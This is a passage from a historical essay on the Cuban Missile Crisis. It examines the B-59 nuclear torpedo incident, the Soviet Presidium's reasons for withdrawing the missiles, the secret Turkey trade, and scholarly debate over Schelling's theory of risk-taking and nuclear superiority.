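That evening, American destroyers forced the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Its crew had endured foul air and temperatures above 50°C. The submarine, commanded by Valentin Savitsky, carried one nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2012), a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that the submarine captains had oral instructions to use such torpedoes if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. Washington had sent Moscow a description of its explosive signals for submarines to surface on 24 October, but the captains later said that they never received it. The men in B-59 had no way to tell that the explosions around them were harmless signals.

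The incident became famous at a conference in Havana in 2002. Vadim Orlov, who had served on B-59, said that three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire the torpedo. Two were willing, but Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, refused. The director of the National Security Archive said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*.

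The historian Serhii Plokhy gave a different account in 2021, placing the worst moment after B-59 had surfaced. The two sides were signalling by searchlight when an American plane dropped flares to light its photographs. Savitsky thought he was under attack. He ordered an emergency dive, told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo and started to go below. The signals officer got stuck in the hatch with his searchlight, which kept Arkhipov outside long enough to see the American destroyer signal an apology. Arkhipov told Savitsky, who cancelled the order.

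Arkhipov's only public statement, which the National Security Archive (2022) published in English, fits Plokhy's version better. Speaking in 1997, Arkhipov said the danger arose while the submarine was on the surface. He described planes passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, blinding searchlights and more than 300 shells fired past the submarine. He said a captain in that position might have dived at once and believed he was at war. He did not mention an order to prepare the nuclear torpedo or his own part in stopping it, but he was angry that the story had come out and wanted to protect the navy's reputation. Orlov and the other submariners who confirmed the order did not see what happened on the tower.

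If Arkhipov vetoed the launch, a rule requiring several officers to agree worked as intended, but if a searchlight jammed in a hatch, the Americans on the surface survived partly by luck. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, said the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo, so B-59 may have been further from firing than either story suggests.

### Hidden danger and visible danger

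The two leaders knew little about most of these incidents. The times below are American.

| Date and hour | What happened | Who knew at the time | Could it have pressed on either leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 October, about midnight | A false alarm sends nuclear-armed interceptors towards take-off at Volk Field. | The bases involved | No |
| 26 October, 4 a.m. | Vandenberg launches a test missile. | The base, but not Washington's leaders | Only Khrushchev, and only if Soviet observers noticed |
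| Night of 26–27 October | A U-2 strays over Siberia. | Both militaries, then both leaders | Yes, both |
| 27 October, daytime | A Soviet missile brings down a U-2 over Cuba. | Both governments | Yes, both |
| 27 October, evening | B-59's captain reportedly calls for the nuclear torpedo. | Men on the submarine | No |
| 28 October, just before 9 a.m. | Moorestown reports a missile heading for Florida. | Radar operators and NORAD | No, because it was over within minutes |

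An incident can start a war without a head of government knowing about it, but it can put pressure on him only if he knows. The B-59 incident was perhaps the most dangerous in the table, but it did not coerce either side. The Americans did not know about the torpedo, and the submariners seem to have kept the story from Moscow too. The report they drafted for their superiors in December 1962 does not mention the incident.

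The Soviet government had secretly sent nearly 100 short-range nuclear weapons to Cuba, many of them for use against an invasion. No lock or code prevented the troops from firing them. On 26 October the Soviet commander, General Issa Pliyev, moved some warheads closer to their missiles on his own authority, and Moscow had to remind him to wait for orders.

If Kennedy had known all this, he would have had an excellent reason not to invade. But the Americans discovered the short-range rockets only late in the crisis, and they did not know that the coastal defence missiles had nuclear warheads. Khrushchev had considered announcing the weapons on the 22nd and decided against it. Gribkov later said that "arcane theories of deterrence" had mattered less to the soldiers than protecting their troops. The weapons left a great deal to chance, but they were not a threat in Schelling's sense, because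 the Soviets had not told the Americans about them.

An opponent can also see a step that no leader ordered. General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, chose not to put the alliance on alert, but the American air commander in Europe raised the readiness of his nuclear bombers anyway. The head of Britain's bomber force prepared to launch within fifteen minutes without asking the prime minister. If Soviet intelligence noticed, it could easily have mistaken these separate decisions for a coordinated plan.

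A leader can fear accidents without knowing of a specific one. Kennedy worried about a clash with a Soviet submarine, although he did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Khrushchev warned him that if war broke out, "it would not be in our power to stop it". The incidents hidden from the two leaders are evidence that their fears were reasonable, but not of how strongly they felt them.

### The choice after the accident

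Even a visible accident doesn't start a nuclear war by itself. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) argues that Schelling and his successors described the slide into war as too automatic, because someone still has to decide to retaliate after an accident, even one that sets off a nuclear weapon. The paper replaces Schelling's curved slope with a cliff that has ledges, where a climber who slips may land injured but still able to climb back up.

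Pauly and McDermott argue that much of the danger comes from the leader who has to choose. He may panic or want revenge. He may also mistake a blunder for a deliberate attack, because leaders tend to think their opponents are more united and better controlled than they really are. His opponent knows this and cannot be sure he will choose sensibly, so a leader can make a believable nuclear threat without giving up control of his weapons.

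Kennedy's response to the loss of the U-2 over Cuba supports the first part of this argument, because the shooting did not commit him to any action. He set aside a plan to attack the missile site responsible. In a recording that Allison and Zelikow quote, he said he saw no good in starting to "sort of half do it". If the Soviets fired again and sent no satisfactory answer, he wanted to announce that American planes had come under fire and then destroy all the anti-aircraft sites.

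The shooting down of an American U-2 over Cuba left Kennedy with worse choices. He was now considering a much larger attack if another incident occurred, and whether one did depended partly on Soviet crews who had already exceeded their orders and on Cuban gunners whom Moscow could not restrain. The White House recording is weaker evidence that emotion played a role, since Kennedy sounds as if he is calculating. But Khrushchev could not hear the recording, and he had to allow for the possibility that Kennedy was less patient than he sounds on it.

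B-59 is a harder case for Pauly and McDermott, because the choice lay with officers at sea and neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had any part in it. In their classification of risks, they do accept that a leader loses the decision when he has delegated it or when someone acts without authority. Their psychology also describes Savitsky, the submarine's captain, well. He had to choose while frightened and exhausted, and he mistook flares for an attack.

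If Savitsky had fired, Kennedy would have had to choose how to respond. An article in Big Issue says that the 10-kiloton warhead might have wiped out the American ships around B-59 and left him few options other than responding in kind. Pauly and McDermott's argument implies that he could still have refused, though he would not have known that the captain, rather than Moscow, had given the order.

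## Why Khrushchev withdrew the missiles

Khrushchev had been willing for two days to remove missiles from Cuba when American destroyers forced the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface on the evening of 27 October. The evidence comes from notes that officials took at meetings of the Presidium, the small committee that ran the Communist Party and, through it, the Soviet Union. The notes are terse, and it is sometimes unclear who is speaking, but they are the closest Soviet equivalent to Kennedy's recordings of his meetings.

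### Before the worst incidents

The Presidium met at 10 p.m. on 22 October, Moscow time, four hours before Kennedy's broadcast. Its members knew he would make an announcement about Cuba, but not what it would be. *Presidium Protocol 60* (1962), the CPSU Central Committee Presidium's notes of that session, records Khrushchev saying that he had meant to intimidate and restrain the United States, and that "we do not want to unleash a war". He said the tragic thing was that the Americans might attack, Soviet forces would respond, and the fighting could grow into a large-scale war.

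Khrushchev and his colleagues considered letting the troops in Cuba use short-range nuclear weapons against an airborne landing. Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, advised them to wait, because otherwise the Americans would have grounds for using nuclear weapons too. According to *Blundering on the Brink* (Radchenko and Zubok, 2023), they ended by ordering General Pliyev not to fire nuclear weapons of any range without orders from Moscow. In *Night Session of the Presidium of the Central Committee, 22–23 October 1962*, the Russian historian Fursenko (2006) gives much of the credit for this restraint to Anastas Mikoyan, the deputy premier, who calmed Khrushchev and discredited Malinovsky.

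Khrushchev was therefore afraid of war before he knew there would be a blockade. His fear came from the autonomous risk of the crisis, and it had not yet led him to offer anything.

By October 25 Khrushchev was ready to trade. According to Protocol 61, written by the Presidium's chief note-taker, he proposed to dismantle the missile sites and let United Nations inspectors check the work if Washington promised "not to touch Cuba". A second official, Aleksei Serov, recorded more of his reasoning. Khrushchev said that withdrawal would not be capitulation, "because if we fire, they will also fire". He argued that the Soviet Union could strike the United States from its own territory, and that a pledge would keep Cuba safe for another two or three years. He considered removing only the medium-range missiles. Everyone present agreed with the plan.

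Neither set of notes mentions an accident, a submarine or a commander exceeding his orders.

Khrushchev vaguely offered Kennedy a deal in his private letter of 26 October. In a passage that the US State Department has published, he wrote that if the United States promised not to invade, the need for Soviet "military specialists" in Cuba would disappear. He also warned that the two leaders could lose control of the crisis. He compared them to men pulling on a rope with the knot of war tied in it, and said the knot might become so tight that even the man who tied it could not undo it.

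The danger Khrushchev described in his letter to Kennedy is very close to Schelling's idea of a shared risk that grows while both sides hold out. But Khrushchev wrote the letter a day after he had decided to trade away the missiles, and he was trying to persuade Kennedy. The letter is therefore good evidence that he expected the danger to worry Kennedy, but weaker evidence of his own motives.

On the 27th Khrushchev demanded more. In *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962), he says that the Americans probably would not bring themselves to attack, although nobody could guarantee it, and that if they also gave up their bases in Turkey and Pakistan, "we will end up victorious". He dropped Pakistan from the letter, which Moscow radio broadcast at 5 p.m., or 10 a.m. in Washington. Later that morning, Washington time, a Soviet missile shot down the U-2 over Cuba. Khrushchev had therefore made both of his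 offers to withdraw before the U-2 was shot down and before the confrontation with B-59.

### The last night

That evening Kennedy publicly accepted the terms of the first letter and did not mention Turkey. He also sent his brother Robert to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, with the secret offer to remove the missiles from Turkey. Robert Kennedy insisted that nobody put the offer in writing. According to Dobrynin's cable, Robert Kennedy also said that the generals wanted the president to let American planes return fire over Cuba, and that this could set off a chain reaction that would be very hard to stop.

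Robert Kennedy warned that his brother might be unable to prevent a general war, not that he would choose one. Of all the messages in the crisis, this was the closest to a spoken version of what Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance."

The warning may have reached Khrushchev too late to affect him. In *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962), the notes for 28 October show him beginning by saying that the Soviet forces have orders to strike back if attacked and that "we agree to dismantle the missile installations". Dobrynin's report appears only on the agenda of a continued session later that day. Khrushchev could have heard about the report earlier, but if he had not, he gave up the missiles before he knew that he would get anything in Turkey.

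In May 2022, the Russian defence ministry declassified over thirty Soviet documents on the crisis. The Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*, a guide to the collection, mainly describes how badly prepared the Soviet expedition was. For instance, troops arrived to find that the tropical climate corroded their equipment. The documents have changed the history of the deployment more than that of the withdrawal.

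Malinovsky reported the loss of the American U-2 to Khrushchev. Radchenko and Zubok point out that he presented the shooting as necessary to stop the Americans photographing Soviet bases, and gave no sign of thinking it might start a war. They nevertheless think that the events of 27 October "spooked" Khrushchev. They emphasise the two U-2 incidents and a message in which Castro urged a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded Cuba. That message certainly appalled Khrushchev, but the outburst they quote dates from 30 October, two days after he announced the withdrawal.

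### What each explanation predicts

The main explanations overlap, but they do not lead one to expect quite the same behaviour.

| Why Khrushchev withdrew | What he should have done if this is right |
|---|---|
| He feared a war that nobody chose | Worried about accidents before deciding, and conceded more as he heard of them |
| He feared a deliberate American attack | Conceded when an attack looked likely, and asked for more when it did not |
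| American forces around Cuba were too strong | Treated the island as indefensible and avoided a fight at sea |
| The American nuclear arsenal was much larger | Doubted that his own arsenal could deter Washington |
| The terms were good enough | Settled when he could get his price, and not before |

Khrushchev moved towards withdrawal twice. Between 23 and 25 October he became willing to trade the missiles for American concessions, and between the afternoon of the 27th and the 28th he stopped bargaining.

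Accidents do not explain Khrushchev's first move toward withdrawal, because the notes record none and the worst of them had not yet happened. An imminent American attack does not explain it well either. Serov quotes him as saying on the 25th that "the USA will not attack Cuba", although he may have meant that it would not attack once there was a deal. The Turkish missiles do not appear in the notes for that day. He did want a pledge not to invade Cuba, but nobody had offered one, and he named it himself as his condition for withdrawing the missiles.

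Khrushchev's remarks on the 22nd fit Schelling's theory better. He feared that a deliberate American attack on Cuba would lead to a Soviet response and then, inadvertently, to a much larger war. This fear falls between the first two rows of the table and is close to Schelling's account of how the blockade could lead to general war.

American strength in the Caribbean made the fear worse. Robert McNamara and McGeorge Bundy argued in the early 1980s that conventional superiority there had settled the crisis, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Annals of Blinksmanship*. They had a motive to say so, since they wanted to discourage President Reagan from nuclear brinkmanship. But the Presidium's behaviour supports their argument. The Presidium recalled the missile ships without a fight, and its discussion of an airborne landing turned at once to nuclear weapons, which suggests that it did not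 expect to hold the island without them. If Khrushchev could not win a small war in Cuba, he would have to accept defeat or escalate.

His second move is much harder to explain, because so much changed overnight. By then he knew about the planes and had Kennedy's public acceptance. In taped memoirs printed in Time's *Khrushchev's Secret Tapes*, he recalled that Soviet intelligence thought an invasion "would probably be unavoidable" without a quick agreement. This suggests he withdrew because he feared a deliberate attack, although he was speaking years later and had a retreat to justify. Thomas Blanton, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be*, instead attributes the settlement to both leaders' sense that they were losing control of events.

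However, the new fears of the 27th explain only a limited part of Khrushchev's decision. He had already accepted that the missiles would go, and he got the public terms he had proposed on the 25th. Overnight, he gave up a public deal over Turkey and the chance to wait for one.

On 30 October Khrushchev gave two accounts of the result. He told the Czechoslovak leader, Antonín Novotný, that "this time we really were on the verge of war", according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* (2022). In notes for a letter to Castro, published by the Wilson Center's Digital Archive, he wrote that the operation had achieved its goal, because the Americans had promised not to invade Cuba. Both accounts may be sincere, but they were also convenient, since Novotný might think Khrushchev had given in too easily and Khrushchev had not consulted Castro.

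### The secret trade

The offer to remove American missiles from Turkey explains Kennedy's behaviour better than Khrushchev's. At the start of the crisis, Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, had suggested trading missile sites in Europe, according to Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022). On the 27th Kennedy told ExComm that any rational man would think it "a very fair trade". Bundy objected that the allies would lose faith in American protection if Washington seemed to bargain away Turkey's defence. Kennedy avoided that loss of faith by making the trade in secret.

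Khrushchev wanted a written record of the arrangement to remove American missiles from Turkey. In a private letter quoted in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*, he told Kennedy that he understood "the delicacy involved for you", but he spelled out the arrangement, and Robert Kennedy refused to accept the letter. Radchenko and Zubok infer from newly available cables that Khrushchev wanted the Americans to use the word "agreement" so that he could present the outcome to his colleagues as an exchange.

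Keeping the trade secret also distorted the evidence. A Pentagon study of the crisis drew the wrong conclusions because it was written without knowledge of the trade. Bundy later admitted that "we misled our colleagues, our countrymen, our successors, and our allies" into thinking that firmness had been enough.

### Did the larger arsenal win?

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig thinks the nuclear balance was a major reason Khrushchev withdrew the missiles. In *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018), he accepts Schelling's picture of a contest in taking risks and argues that nuclear superiority helps a country win it. A country with more weapons can destroy more of its enemy's forces, so it expects to suffer less in a war. It can therefore tolerate a higher risk and will outlast its opponent unless war breaks out first.

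The earlier Chicken payoffs illustrate this. A player who stands to lose 10 in a war gives way once the risk of war passes 18 per cent, while one who stands to lose only 5 can hold out until it reaches 33 per cent. But if the losses are 100 and 50, the players give way at about 2 and 4 per cent, and only a remarkably well-informed leader could exploit that gap. If both losses mean the end of the country, there may be no gap. Charles Glaser, a critic of Kroenig, similarly argues that after tens of nuclear explosions on major cities, differences in the size of the attack are probably illusory.

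Kroenig's account of the missile crisis relies partly on what American officials said about nuclear superiority. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary and a member of ExComm, thought that nuclear preponderance had "made the Russians back off". *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, a Stimson Center paper (Preble and Ruiz 2026), replies that Dillon did not know about the Turkish trade and did not have to make the decision. Kennedy did have to make it, and he took a different view. On 16 October he said of the Soviets, "They've got enough to blow us up now anyway." He later told McNamara that the missiles in Cuba alone would have been "a substantial deterrent to me".

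These remarks are strong evidence that nuclear superiority did not make Kennedy feel safe, but they reveal little about Khrushchev, who might have been frightened by an advantage that Kennedy thought useless. Khrushchev's remark on the 25th that he could strike the United States from Soviet soil is better evidence against Kroenig. He may have been consoling his colleagues, but it would be an odd thing to say if he was trying to persuade them that their arsenal was too small.

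Preble and Ruiz also repeat a logical objection by Todd Sechser. If the nuclear balance decides who will win, and both sides know the balance, the weaker side should concede before a crisis begins. If they do not know it, the balance cannot decide the outcome. This objection refutes the theory that arsenals alone determine the outcome, but it is weaker against the claim that a larger arsenal improves the odds, since leaders could still be unsure of each other's resolve for other reasons.

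Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested nuclear coercion on a larger scale in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017). According to Preble and Ruiz, the book reports that states with a nuclear monopoly over their opponent succeeded in 16 per cent of attempts at compellence, while states without nuclear weapons succeeded in 33 per cent. The result is striking because a monopoly is the most extreme form of nuclear superiority. However, it does not directly test the Cuban case, where both sides had nuclear weapons, and nuclear states may succeed less often because they make harder demands.

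Preble and Ruiz go too far when they conclude that nuclear superiority could not compel anyone, because they also insist that each crisis is unique and cannot test a general law. If they are right about that, the Cuban crisis can neither confirm nor refute Kroenig's claim.

### A contest that ended in a bargain

Kroenig disputes what decides a contest in risk-taking, but the historian Marc Trachtenberg doubted that the crisis had been one. He went through the American records in 1985 and found no sign that Kennedy's advisers wanted to keep trying to show more resolve than the Soviets. This is a serious objection to Schelling's description of the crisis as a competition. It is a less serious objection to his claim that a shared risk of war can make one side back down, because that risk can arise without either side intending it, and American records cannot show how dangerous the crisis looked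 from Moscow.

Frank Zagare, a game theorist, objected in 2014 that the theory gets the ending wrong. He relied on a formal version that Robert Powell had worked out in the 1980s. In Powell's game, the players take turns, and each can give in, attack or escalate. Escalating adds to a risk of disaster that neither controls, and play continues until someone gives in or disaster happens. Once a crisis begins, it can end only in victory for one side or in catastrophe. The missile crisis ended in a compromise, so Zagare concludes that a shared fear of losing control cannot explain it.

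The conclusion holds for Powell's game, but players in that game cannot propose a deal, so it could not have produced a compromise whatever they feared. The model by Dixit and colleagues at least allows both sides to concede on the same day. Schelling's own text is less restrictive than either model. He wrote that a shared risk can force the two sides to negotiate, and that the result need not favour the side that created the risk. On that view, Kennedy could raise the danger with a blockade and then have to concede something to end it, which is roughly what he did.

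Schelling can avoid Zagare's objection by allowing that shared risk can lead to victory, defeat or a bargain, but then the bargain of 28 October is no evidence that shared risk was at work. The bargain was also uneven, because the missiles in Turkey were obsolete and Washington had already thought of removing them. Radchenko and Zubok write that Khrushchev "capitulated", but they also credit both leaders with a negotiated solution.

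Schelling also remarked that retreating from a dangerous situation hurts a leader's pride less than retreating from an opponent, which fits Khrushchev rather well. Khrushchev could not reveal the agreement about the missiles in Turkey, but he could say that he had saved the world from a war. He had begun preparing his colleagues on October 25, when he told them that withdrawing was neither capitulation nor cowardice. The danger may have helped him withdraw by giving him a respectable reason, even if he had other reasons for wanting to.

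The political scientist Joshua Rovner suspects that threats of this kind may have no effect. He made his case in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), a set of responses to Pauly and McDermott's article. Leaders overrate each other's control, as Pauly and McDermott had noted, so they are slow to believe that an opponent might blunder into war. A leader under pressure may also miss a vague threat or take it for a lack of resolve. Fear of nuclear weapons keeps everyone from using them, with or without such threats.

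Kennedy's side provides some support, since the loss of the U-2 over Cuba seemed to Washington to be a Soviet decision. But Rovner allows that fear of nuclear weapons makes leaders settle, and this effect is hard to separate from Schelling's mechanism, which depends on the same fear. Khrushchev also did not assume that the Americans had everything under control. In his letter of 28 October he complained about the U-2 that had strayed over Siberia, and warned that Soviet forces could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber and been pushed into a fateful step. He had noticed the danger of an accident, but he wrote the letter to announce the withdrawal, so it cannot show whether that danger had changed his mind.
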